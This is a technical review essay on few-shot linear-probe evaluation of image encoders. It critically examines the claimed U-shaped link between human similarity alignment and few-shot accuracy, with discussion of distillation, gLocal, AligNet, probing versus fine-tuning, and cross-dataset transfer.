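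Published gains from new image–text objectives reflect several changes made together. SigLIP 2 added captioning and self-supervised objectives to SigLIP and changed the mix of training data. Its 10-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.1% for the B model at 224 pixels, and from 79.4% to 80.4% for the So400m model at 384. *TULIP* (2025) started from SigLIP's weights, continued training on 500 million examples with extra contrastive and reconstruction objectives, and reached 73.8% for the B model and 80.9% for So400m. Both improvements are smaller for the larger model, so a new objective may help a large encoder much less than a small one.

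### Distillation

In distillation, a network learns to match the outputs of another, usually larger, network called the teacher. Sucholutsky and Griffiths find that distillation improves few-shot accuracy, and they rank this as their best-supported pattern. One plausible explanation is that the teacher's outputs indicate how similar an image is to many classes, whereas a label gives only one class.

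Their list is well suited to checking the pattern because it has 18 pairs of models whose names differ only in a distillation tag, 14 from the XCiT family of Transformers and four from ResMLP. The models in each pair have the same architecture, size and input resolution, but the distilled model also benefits during training from what its teacher learned.

Distillation also complicates comparisons of model size. Siméoni and colleagues distilled the smaller DINOv3 models from the 7-billion-parameter one, and Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller DINOv2 models from the largest. DINOv2-small's strong result on FewTrans therefore reflects both its 142 million training images and a teacher about 50 times its size. A network of DINOv2-small's size trained from scratch on the same images would probably score lower.

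### Scores cluster by family

Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that models from the same family tend to get similar scores. Almost all the MobileNets had low few-shot accuracy, almost all the NFNets (convolutional networks without batch normalisation) had medium to high accuracy, and all the BEiT models had high accuracy.

These clusters can't be attributed to architecture. MobileNets are small by design, so their cluster may reflect size. BEiT is an ordinary Vision Transformer that first learns by filling in hidden patches, which puts it in the reconstruction group that Dubois and colleagues found hard to probe. Its high scores here don't contradict that finding, because the BEiT models in timm had gone on to train with labels, on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. The scores are therefore evidence about the whole sequence of training, and only weak evidence about reconstruction on its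 own.

Some comparisons within a model family are more informative because the models differ in only one way. Pruning EfficientNets, which removes part of the network to reduce the computation it needs, left few-shot accuracy about the same, and adding batch normalisation to VGG networks raised it slightly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths ranked these comparisons last by evidence.

Clustering also makes a large sample less informative than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the 491 models came in families of ten, and that 70% of the variation in both few-shot accuracy and ImageNet accuracy lay between families. The sample would then estimate the correlation between the two about as precisely as 91 independent models would, and the 95% margin on a correlation near zero would grow from ±0.09 to ±0.21. Resampling whole families instead of single models gives a margin that accounts for the clustering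 without requiring a guess at these figures.

### Newer encoders and greyscale images

Few-shot probe scores on CIFAR-100 are hard to find for the encoders that researchers now use most. Siméoni and colleagues report probes fitted on full training sets for DINOv3, as do Odonnat and colleagues for AIMv2, and the 10-shot scores for SigLIP 2 are on ImageNet. Full-data rankings are a poor substitute because the order of the models often changes when probes are fitted on few examples per class.

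There is even less evidence on greyscale images. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* has one clean comparison on MNIST, between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network did better, probably because of that training, since the two have the same architecture, size and training images. The scores average 25 draws and use the best of several classifiers for each network, which may make both scores too high. For Fashion-MNIST, the main source is the 491-model study, which doesn't break down the effects of size, data or distillation by dataset. Its supplement contains the full results, so comparing the 18 distillation pairs and six data pairs could answer part of the question without fitting new probes.

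## Using the scores to test a claim about models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths ran their probes to test a theory that an encoder learns well from few labels if it either agrees strongly or disagrees strongly with people about which images are alike. Encoders in between should do worst, so a plot of few-shot accuracy against alignment with people should form a U. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report this shape across their 491 models. The evidence is fairly good for the right arm of the U, where alignment is high, and much weaker for the left.

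### Triplet alignment

The theory compares an encoder with people through one type of question: is image i closer to image j than to image k? People answer from their sense of similarity, and the encoder's answer comes from the distances between its features. An encoder that places a leopard nearer to a spotted sofa than to a lion disagrees with most people on that triplet. A set of n images gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, or 485,100 for 100 images. Triplet alignment is the share of them on which the encoder and people agree, and e is the share on which they disagree, so alignment is 1 − e. (The paper's formula for randomly sampled triplets has an equals sign where it needs "differs", but the proofs treat e as disagreement.)

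Sucholutsky and Griffiths chose triplets because the order of distances can be compared between any two encoders, even if their feature vectors have different lengths and unrelated axes. The answer to each triplet question is also a single bit, which lets them use information theory.

### From disagreement to the number of labels

The derivation involves a teacher and a student who both know the same n objects. The teacher sees a new object and describes it only by answering triplet questions, such as whether it is closer to the lion or to the sofa. The student must work out where the object lies among the others. An earlier result by Jamieson and Nowak shows that if the two share the same d-dimensional similarity space, the student needs at least on the order of d log n answers.

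If their spaces differ, a share e of the answers is wrong from the student's point of view. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a binary symmetric channel, a standard model of a noisy line that flips each bit with probability e. The most information that such a line can carry per bit sent is its capacity:

C(e) = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The student therefore needs at least 1/C(e) answers for every one that a perfectly aligned student needs:

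| Disagreement e | Capacity | Answers needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.03 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The capacity is the same at 0.1 and 0.9 because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are reversed can flip them all and have only 10% wrong. At 0.5 the answers carry no information. The last step is to replace answers with labels. Earlier work by Sucholutsky and others showed that class labels can be rewritten as triplets, since a label implies that an image is closer to its own class than to others. An encoder that needs fewer triplets should then need fewer labels.

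### Gaps in the argument

The theorem states that the encoder further from e = 0.5 needs fewer answers, but the proof compares only lower bounds on those numbers. If one encoder needs at least 20 answers and another at least 85, the first could still need 200 and the second 90. The theorem's order would follow if both encoders came equally close to their bounds. Shannon's coding theorem shows that communication over a noisy line can come close to capacity, but only if the sender adds redundancy designed for that noise and the receiver decodes it, and image labels contain no such code.

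Sending a bit again over a noisy line helps because the flips are independent. An encoder's disagreements with people are fixed, so if it places leopards near spotted sofas, every additional leopard label is affected by the same problem.

The left arm also requires that the student know to reverse the answers, and a linear probe has no obvious way to do this. At 1 shot, it labels a new image roughly by the nearest support image. If most images lay closer to the other class's example than to their own, the probe would get most two-class decisions wrong, and nothing in its support set would show that it should reverse them.

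A poorly aligned encoder can still be good at few-shot learning for a simpler reason. People's judgments mostly concern how different kinds of things relate, such as whether a chair is more like a table or a lamp, while a probe mainly needs the images of each kind to lie close together. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) measured both with a task in which 473 people picked the odd one out of three pictures. When the pictures came from three different categories, a large Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's labels matched the majority choice on only 35% of triplets, where guessing gives 33%. When two of the pictures came from the same class, it matched on 94%, while one person matched the majority of the others on 89%. The pictures came from ImageNet, which favours this encoder, but the result shows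 that an encoder can agree with people about how categories relate barely more often than chance and still separate those categories very well.

### The test on 491 models

For their human data, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people, who had rated pairs of images on a scale from 0 to 10. The images came from six sets. One mixes many kinds of object, and the other five each contain a single kind, namely animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables. The ratings are averaged over people because collecting enough judgments from each individual would have been difficult, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that the average may not represent any one person.

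Sucholutsky and Griffiths computed three measures of alignment, including the triplet alignment used in their theory, and averaged each over the six sets. Spearman alignment is the correlation between the rank orders of the human and model similarities, and it is nearly interchangeable with triplet alignment across the models (correlation 0.992). Pearson alignment also uses the sizes of the similarities and is less closely related to triplet alignment (0.824). The main plots use Pearson alignment because it best predicted the probe scores and other outcomes. Sucholutsky and Griffiths think this suggests that the sizes of people's ratings contain useful information, and note that the theory would need extending to cover them.

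An ordinary correlation would miss a U, because the two arms cancel. They therefore converted each model's alignment x to

z² = ((x − μ)/σ)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the 491 models. This is near zero for a typical model and large for one that is unusually well or badly aligned. If the U has its lowest point at the mean, z² and few-shot accuracy should be positively correlated.

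Better models might be both more unusual in their alignment and better at everything, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths used a partial correlation that adjusts for ImageNet accuracy. With x for z², y for few-shot accuracy and a for ImageNet accuracy, it is

r(x, y | a) = (r_xy − r_xa r_ya) / √((1 − r_xa²)(1 − r_ya²))

The partial correlation equals the correlation between the residuals of x and y after each is fitted with a straight line on a. For example, if z² correlated at 0.5 with few-shot accuracy and at 0.3 with ImageNet accuracy (both invented values), the partial correlation would be 0.42, using the measured correlation of 0.68 between ImageNet accuracy and 1-shot CIFAR accuracy.

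The partial correlations were positive and significant on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in 1-shot accuracy, a correlation of about 0.45. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call this impressive because architecture, optimiser, random seed and many other things also affect a score. If the 20% is the square of the partial correlation, as their method suggests, it applies only to the variance that ImageNet accuracy leaves unexplained, which is about 54% of the total. Alignment would then explain about 11% of the total variance beyond what ImageNet accuracy explains.

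The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST and smallest on MNIST. The paper's explanation is that alignment predicts best on images like those people judged, which were photographs of objects. To test this, someone could collect similarity judgments for images of digits or clothes, measure alignment on those, and see whether the prediction on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST improves.

### Where the U should have its lowest point

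The theory puts the lowest point at a triplet alignment of 0.5, but z² puts it at the mean of the models in the timm library. Adding 100 well-aligned models to the library would raise the mean and move some models from "medium" to "low". Using the mean makes the three alignment measures comparable, but it tests the theory only if the mean is close to 0.5.

The paper doesn't state the mean. Its appendix mentions weaker models with alignment "near 0.5" but doesn't specify the measure. If that is a Pearson correlation, as in the appendix's plot, it isn't equivalent to the theory's 0.5, which is a triplet alignment. An encoder unrelated to human judgment has a triplet alignment of 0.5 but a correlation of 0. For similarities that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to agreement on about two thirds of triplets.

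A rough estimate comes from the AligNet work, where Muttenthaler and colleagues measured seven encoders against ratings from the same six sets. With the sets weighted equally, the Spearman correlations of the unmodified encoders range from 0.20 for the large supervised Vision Transformer to 0.46 for DINOv2. The bell-curve conversion turns these into agreement on 57% to 66% of triplets. The three supervised encoders, which are most like the 491, fall between 57% and 61%.

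If most of the 491 models also lie above 50%, those models are on the right arm. The theory would then predict that their accuracy rises with alignment, and that a model at 57% needs roughly five times as many answers as one at 66%. Poorly aligned models that beat models with average alignment would count against the theory. Some models may lie below 50%, and the triplet alignments in the supplement would show whether any do.

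The z² correlation also can't show that the left arm exists. If alignment were normally distributed, and accuracy were flat below the average alignment and rose linearly above it, there would be no left arm, yet z² and accuracy would correlate at 0.48, slightly more than the observed figure. A better test would fit separate slopes below and above the lowest point and check that the first is negative. Another would fit a curve whose lowest point can lie anywhere and compare its position with 0.5.

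The direct evidence for the left arm is a comparison of three groups of five models, those with the highest, the lowest and the most average alignment. The most aligned group had by far the best CIFAR-100 accuracy at every number of shots, and the least aligned group generally beat the average one. The same groups also differ on three harder versions of ImageNet. With groups chosen by Pearson alignment, top-1 accuracy was:

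| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the mean | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These figures are not adjusted for ImageNet accuracy, and the models had trained on these classes. The figures suggest that the five least aligned models were simply strong models, which would raise their few-shot accuracy whether or not low alignment helped.

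### Do a few families form the left arm?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the high-scoring BEiT models all had very low alignment. There are four of these models, in two sizes at two input resolutions each, so they could make up most of the group of five. Their extra training on the larger ImageNet is another possible reason for their accuracy.

The four BEiT models can't produce the whole correlation, though. If they lay three standard deviations below the mean in alignment and two above it in accuracy, and the other 487 models followed a bell curve, the four would add only about 0.08 to the correlation. BEiT could therefore account for much of the visible left arm, but the overall correlation more likely comes from the right arm. Rerunning the group comparison without BEiT would show how much of the left arm remains.

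Model families also differ in alignment across the rest of the plot. Almost all the low-scoring MobileNets had low to medium alignment, and almost all the NFNets had high alignment. So some of the networks at the bottom of the U are small by design. The adjustment for ImageNet accuracy removes only a linear effect, and alignment has a weak U-shaped relation with ImageNet accuracy too.

Related models also widen the margin of error. If the 491 models counted as independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 would be about 0.38 to 0.52. If they were equivalent to 91 independent models, as in the earlier illustration with families of ten, it would be 0.27 to 0.60. The CIFAR-100 correlation would still be significant. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also report 18 correlations between z² and accuracy on the altered ImageNets, from 0.11 to 0.24. All 18 are significant if the 491 models are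 treated as independent, but only four would be with 91.

Models with different architectures can be related too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared the representations of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The models grouped most clearly by training objective, while architecture and size mattered little. Resampling by architecture family may therefore still overstate how many independent models there are. The link between how similar two models' representations were and how similarly they performed was strong on datasets covering a single domain, but consistently weak on specialised ones such as medical images.

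Some training choices raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Sucholutsky and Griffiths linked distillation and pre-training on the larger ImageNet to higher accuracy, and both also went with higher alignment. But extra depth raised only alignment in plain ResNets and only accuracy in ResNet-RS, and batch normalisation slightly raised the accuracy of VGG networks while lowering their alignment. If alignment were a main cause of few-shot accuracy, the two should have moved together more often.

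### Changing alignment directly: gLocal

A correlation across models can't show whether raising an encoder's alignment would improve the encoder. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues tested this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) by editing the features of fixed encoders. They used THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each encoder, they learned a matrix that multiplies its features so that the resulting similarities predict the human choices.

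The naive transform, the simplest version, maximises agreement with human judgments, and its only constraint is a penalty on large entries in the matrix. The gLocal transform adds two constraints. One keeps the matrix close to a multiple of the identity, which would leave the geometry unchanged. The other keeps images near their original neighbours, using ImageNet images that need no human judgments. The naive transform preserved the nearest neighbour of 12% of images, compared with 76% for gLocal.

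They then fitted 5-shot logistic regressions on six datasets. The table shows average accuracy, along with the Spearman correlation with human ratings collected by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, the source of the ratings in the 491-model study:

| CLIP encoder | Alignment: original | naive | gLocal | 5-shot accuracy: original | naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
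| ViT-L | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| ViT-L, trained on 2 billion pairs | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |

The two transforms gave the first ViT-L the same alignment score but few-shot accuracies 22 points apart. The score alone doesn't determine how well an encoder learns from few labels. The naive transform probably hurts because the THINGS triplets consist of random objects, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as animals and tools. Fitting only those choices removes finer distinctions that many classification tasks need.

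Two features of the protocol make the gains more believable. Cross-validation over a wide grid set the penalty in each logistic regression, so a transform couldn't gain or lose accuracy just by rescaling the features. Muttenthaler and colleagues also chose the gLocal settings that best predicted human choices, rather than tuning them on few-shot accuracy.

Most of the gain came from tasks with broad classes. In Entity-13, each class is a group of ImageNet classes, and the test images come from members of the group that the probe never saw. On this task, gLocal raised ViT-L's score from 65.3% to 71.9%. On ordinary CIFAR-100, it changed the scores of the four CLIP encoders by less than one point, raising two and lowering two.

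gLocal lowered 5-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 for every encoder trained on ImageNet, the kind in the 491-model study. AlexNet lost 5.4 points, VGG-16 6.5, ResNet-18 2.2 and ResNet-50 3.2. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these encoders may lack the concepts people use to organise objects, so a linear transform can't bring them out. A supporter of the U-shaped relationship could reply that the transform only moved these encoders from low to medium alignment, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn can hurt performance. Testing that reply would require plotting accuracy against alignment for transforms of increasing strength.

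One experiment bears directly on the left arm. Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human choice with one of the two objects the person had not picked, selected at random, then trained the same transform on these reversed choices. If strong disagreement were as useful as strong agreement, few-shot accuracy should have risen. For all the CLIP encoders, it was slightly below the original and well below gLocal. The test is imperfect because the random selection makes the reversal noisy, but the result does not support the left arm.

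### Changing alignment directly: AligNet

The AligNet method changes the encoder's weights, which gLocal leaves alone. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on November 11, 2025, the day it appeared in Nature. Muttenthaler and colleagues first turned a large SigLIP image encoder into a teacher by applying a linear transform fitted to the THINGS choices. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement between people limits accuracy on this task to about 67%. They then used the teacher to generate similarity probabilities for 10 million triplets of ImageNet images, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they fine-tuned other encoders to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

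They froze the fine-tuned encoders and fitted 1-shot linear probes on ten datasets, including CIFAR-100, ImageNet and sets of bird, flower and scene images. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset. The most striking gain was for DINOv2 on cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose 2.7-fold. The original encoder can't have scored above 37% there, so the ratio partly reflects a low starting point.

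These results are the best evidence that the right arm is more than a correlation, but fine-tuning on a strong teacher's outputs is also distillation, which improves few-shot accuracy by itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues built a control by fine-tuning the same encoders on the teacher before its human alignment. For the base-sized supervised Vision Transformer, the correlation with the mixed-object ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.42 with the control and to 0.70 with AligNet. The correlation with ratings within single categories rose from 0.23 to 0.42 with the control and to 0.45 with AligNet. So ordinary distillation produced over half of the first increase and nearly all of the second. The headline 1-shot comparison is between AligNet and the original encoders, so it combines the effects of the human judgments and distillation.

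Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the human part matters because some fine-tuned encoders beat the teacher on Entity-30, another dataset with broad classes. They add that encoders already trained on ImageNet improved at 1-shot ImageNet, so exposure to its images alone can't explain the gain. The control could also test the U. Its alignment is 0.42, between the original's 0.09 and AligNet's 0.70. If the U describes what happens when alignment changes, a 1-shot probe on the control should do worse than one on the original. If accuracy instead rises steadily from the original through the control to AligNet, low alignment gave no advantage.

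AligNet also made the encoders hard to rank by alignment. Their correlations with one set of human similarity judgments ranged from 0.04 to 0.49 before fine-tuning and from 0.74 to 0.75 afterwards. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found a related problem with fitted alignment scores. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices with linear transforms, then used each in turn to simulate human responses. The model that generated the responses was the best predictor of them less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. The 491-model study describes no such fitting, so this problem probably affects its alignment scores less.

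### Few-shot learning as a cause of alignment

The correlation could also arise because learning to learn from few examples makes an encoder's features more human-like. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence model, together with a linear projection of a frozen encoder's features, on thousands of few-shot tasks. In each task, the model had to infer a concept such as "small animals" from a short series of images and their outcomes. Although the training used no human similarity judgments, the projected features predicted people's THINGS choices better than the original features did for SigLIP 2, MAE, DINOv3 and CLIP.

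Demircan and colleagues then trained a model on the same concepts without requiring it to infer each task from examples. This control predicted human behaviour less well in most comparisons, which suggests that the few-shot requirement contributed to the gain. Tasks based on textures and object parts also worked less well than those based on high-level concepts. However, the concepts came from the internal features of a CLIP model, which had learned from captions written by people, so the tasks already contained some human knowledge about which things belong together.

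## What a good score shows about a model

It takes separate checks to show that a model with a high n-shot score will do well once someone adapts it to a task, that it will do well on other kinds of images, or that it has learned the concepts behind the labels. People tend to draw all three conclusions from the score, but it measures none of them directly.

### Accuracy after adaptation

In the FewTrans tests, Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP's image encoder in nine ways, and the linear probe came last on all ten datasets. It averaged 77.2%, against 81.0% for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 83.7% and 88.0%. The gap was under half a point on flowers but about 8 points on quick drawings and plant diseases. For someone who plans to fine-tune, a probe score is therefore a low estimate of the model's performance after fine-tuning.

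A low estimate would still rank encoders correctly if it were equally low for all of them, but it isn't. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists ImageNet probe accuracies for several self-supervised encoders, and *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) gives fine-tuned accuracies for four of the same methods, in the ViT-B size:

| Encoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
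| DINO | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT | 56.7% | 83.2% |

DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE rank in opposite orders under the probe and after fine-tuning. The clearer result is that the gap between the best and worst of them shrinks from 21 points to 0.8 with fine-tuning. The larger ViT-L versions differ more after fine-tuning, with MAE 1.8 points ahead of MoCo v3 even though MoCo v3 has the higher probe accuracy.

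Masked autoencoders (MAEs) do badly under a linear probe because reconstruction objectives have high usability error, as Dubois and colleagues found. Retraining only the last of a ViT-L MAE's 24 blocks raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and retraining only the feedforward half of that block gave 79.1%. The probe score also depends on the decoder, a second network that rebuilds the hidden pixels during pretraining. If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in rebuilding pixels. A deeper decoder raised probe accuracy by up to 8 points but barely changed fine-tuned accuracy, which was 84.8% with one decoder block and 84.9% with eight.

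The MAE paper describes probe and fine-tuned scores as "largely uncorrelated", which slightly overstates the result. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.57 across the 15 versions of the ViT-L in its tests of decoder width, mask tokens, reconstruction targets, augmentation and masking patterns. The fine-tuned scores span only 2.6 points, compared with 14.3 for the probe.

The relation is stronger across different self-supervised models. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) compares several ways of scoring models on ImageNet. Linear probing had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the other ImageNet scores, compared with 0.79 for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels best predicted fine-tuned accuracy on eleven other datasets, so a small fine-tuning test is a better way than a probe to predict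 how well a model will fine-tune.

But fine-tuning can fail when labels are very scarce. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) describes tests that retrained the last block of MAE encoders on a few labelled images. Retraining generally helped, but the largest encoder, a ViT-H, overfitted so badly that its accuracy fell to chance, and only a linear probe worked. Luo and colleagues saw no such collapse when they fine-tuned whole encoders on at most 10 images per class, which they attribute to how little the weights changed. Their encoders were also smaller, and they used the hyperparameter ensemble.

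Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found a different cost. They probed and fine-tuned the same encoders, then tested them on images like the training images and on shifted ones, such as paintings for a classifier trained on sketches. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
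|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe won on eight of the ten shifted datasets. Most of the average gap came from three of them, where the probe led by 18 to 24 points.

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-layer linear model that predicts v · (Bx), where x is the image, B the encoder and v the classifier. For squared error, each training image changes B by an amount proportional to its prediction error times vxᵀ. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training image, then xᵀu = 0 and Bu never changes. Because the classifier starts from random weights, the early errors are large, and the features of training-like images move a lot while v is still changing. The final v suits the moved features but not those that didn't move. Fitting the probe first makes the early errors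 small, so the features barely move.

Measurements on one dataset of animal photographs partly support this. Fine-tuning moved the features of training-like images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning made both movements nearly 20 times smaller.

The probe's advantage depends on good features and a large shift. With a weaker encoder, fine-tuning beat the probe on the shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%. It also scored almost 10 points higher on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely resembles CIFAR-10. The training sets had 20,000 images or more, so it isn't clear how much of this carries over to n-shot tasks. FewTrans doesn't test this, because it has no shifted test images.

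### Accuracy on other kinds of images

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between the ImageNet accuracy of convolutional networks and the accuracy of logistic regression on their frozen features for other datasets. Later tests used more unusual images. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) compares self-supervised networks on ten datasets, including CIFAR-100. ImageNet probe accuracy tracked accuracy on the datasets that look like ImageNet and was less informative about the rest. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) covers 19 architectures with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on camera-trap photographs of animals, which is unsurprising given how many animal classes ImageNet has.

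Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, fitted probes on 46 frozen encoders for nine ecology tasks, including identifying fungi and recognising animal behaviour from drone video. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score. AIMv2 and DINOv2 both had an ImageNet accuracy of 86.7%, but DINOv2 scored 75.2 on predicting fish traits, while AIMv2 scored 59.2.

The rank correlation was 0.55 for all 46 encoders and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens uses the formula ½(1 − ρ) to convert these into the chance that, of two encoders, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse, and gets 22% and 30%. That formula is correct for Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the wrong order, but Stevens reports Spearman's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chances are about 31% and 36%. The drop in correlation among the stronger encoders is less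 certain than Stevens suggests, because the 95% interval for the 0.42 figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65 and correlations tend to fall when the models cover a narrower range.

These studies use ImageNet as the predictor, but the published FewTrans scores allow a small test of CIFAR-100. The table below ranks nine of the benchmark's encoders by their fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-100 and gives the rank correlation with each of the other datasets. The last column replaces CIFAR-100 with the average of the nine datasets other than the one in that row. CLIP's scores come from its image encoder alone. The table omits ResNet-50 because it came last everywhere, which would inflate the correlations.

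| Dataset to predict | From CIFAR-100 | From the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Human actions | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Quick drawings | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Textures | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Flowers | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Plant diseases | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Fungi | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Satellite images | −0.09 | −0.43 |

CIFAR-100 predicted the encoders' ranking best for sketches of everyday objects and poorly for fungi and plant diseases. The average of several datasets predicted it better in six of nine cases. On satellite images, all nine encoders scored within 3 points of one another, so their order is mostly noise. With only nine encoders, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the table can't establish the correlation for any one dataset.

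Broader suites of datasets are the usual remedy. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) sorts its 19 tasks into three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and structured tasks such as counting objects. Each task has 1,000 training images, which gives CIFAR-100 about 10 per class. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches*, by Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, combines VTAB with Meta-Dataset, which draws many small tasks from ten sources. It reports the three VTAB groups separately as well as together, since a single average can hide a weakness.

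The largest BiT model in their results, pretrained on 300 million images, had one such weakness. It had the best average accuracy but did no better than much smaller models on quick drawings and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Omniglot is the closest of these datasets to MNIST, so a large encoder's lead on photographs may not extend to digits.

A suite also needs tasks hard enough to separate models. Luo and colleagues excluded Oxford Pets, Food101 and Caltech101 as too easy. They point out that recent methods average over 90% on five of the 11 datasets in an older suite, even with few labels. Their own suite has begun to saturate too, as three encoders score between 99.6% and 99.9% on its flower dataset.

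### Has the model learned the concept?

If a probe recognises tractors, the encoder's features contain enough information to pick them out, but the difference between tractors and other things may account for little of the variation in those features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) separates these two properties. It calls a quantity decodable if a linear probe can read it from the features, and dominant if it accounts for most of their variance.

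Suppose an encoder outputs 1,002 numbers. Two are an object's horizontal and vertical position, each with a variance of 1, and the other 1,000 are unrelated to position, each with a variance of 0.1. A probe can recover the position exactly, yet position accounts for only 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%, of the total variance.

Even random features can make a quantity decodable if there are enough of them. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a linear readout with average squared error at most ε exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of random features reaches

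d = kK²R²/(εδ)

Here k is the number of quantities to decode, K is the largest size a feature can have, and R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the image. A model could therefore reach high probe accuracy by having many features, without any learning.

A reversed probe, which predicts the features from the known quantities, measures dominance. The share of feature variance it explains is called the reverse predictivity. With r independent quantities, this share can't exceed the share captured by the first r principal components (the directions in which the features vary most). This ceiling differs between encoders, so dividing by it makes them easier to compare.

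They tested encoders on drawings of people and animals, with 12 known position coordinates per drawing and 5,000 training images. Each encoder had a control, an untrained copy with the same architecture and random weights. A score of 1 means perfect prediction:

| Features | Probe: pretrained | Probe: untrained | Share of ceiling: pretrained | Share of ceiling: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
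| DINOv2, ViT-B | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The pretrained ResNet-50 had a probe score of 0.93, but its untrained copy scored 0.95 and a probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, scored 0.995, so a high probe score isn't proof of learning. Pretraining helped the Transformers on both measures, but positions took up at most about a third of the share available to them. The pixels reached 0.42 of their ceiling, more than any Transformer in the table, so a high share isn't proof of learning either. Kutluozen and colleagues treat low values as evidence against dominance and high values as inconclusive.

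With a fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 control scored 0.33, half of what it reached when the penalty was cross-validated. Its features had far less variance than the pretrained ones, so the same penalty constrained its probe much more. An untuned control can therefore make pretraining look more useful than it was. A single random copy may also be unusual, so the main comparisons for DINOv3 use five.

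Positions in simple drawings are easy to predict from random features, but object classes in photographs are much harder. The objection also weakens as labels become scarce. For two classes with separation S = 0.02, within-class variation spread over 1,000 directions, and no overlap terms, the formula of Sorscher and colleagues gives an error of about 38% at 1 shot and under 0.1% at 100 shots. A probe with many labels can use a small class difference that a 1-shot probe misses, so a high 1-shot score is better evidence than a high full-data score that differences between classes are prominent in the features. A high 1-shot score still doesn't show which differences the probe uses, since the background might separate the classes as well as the objects do.

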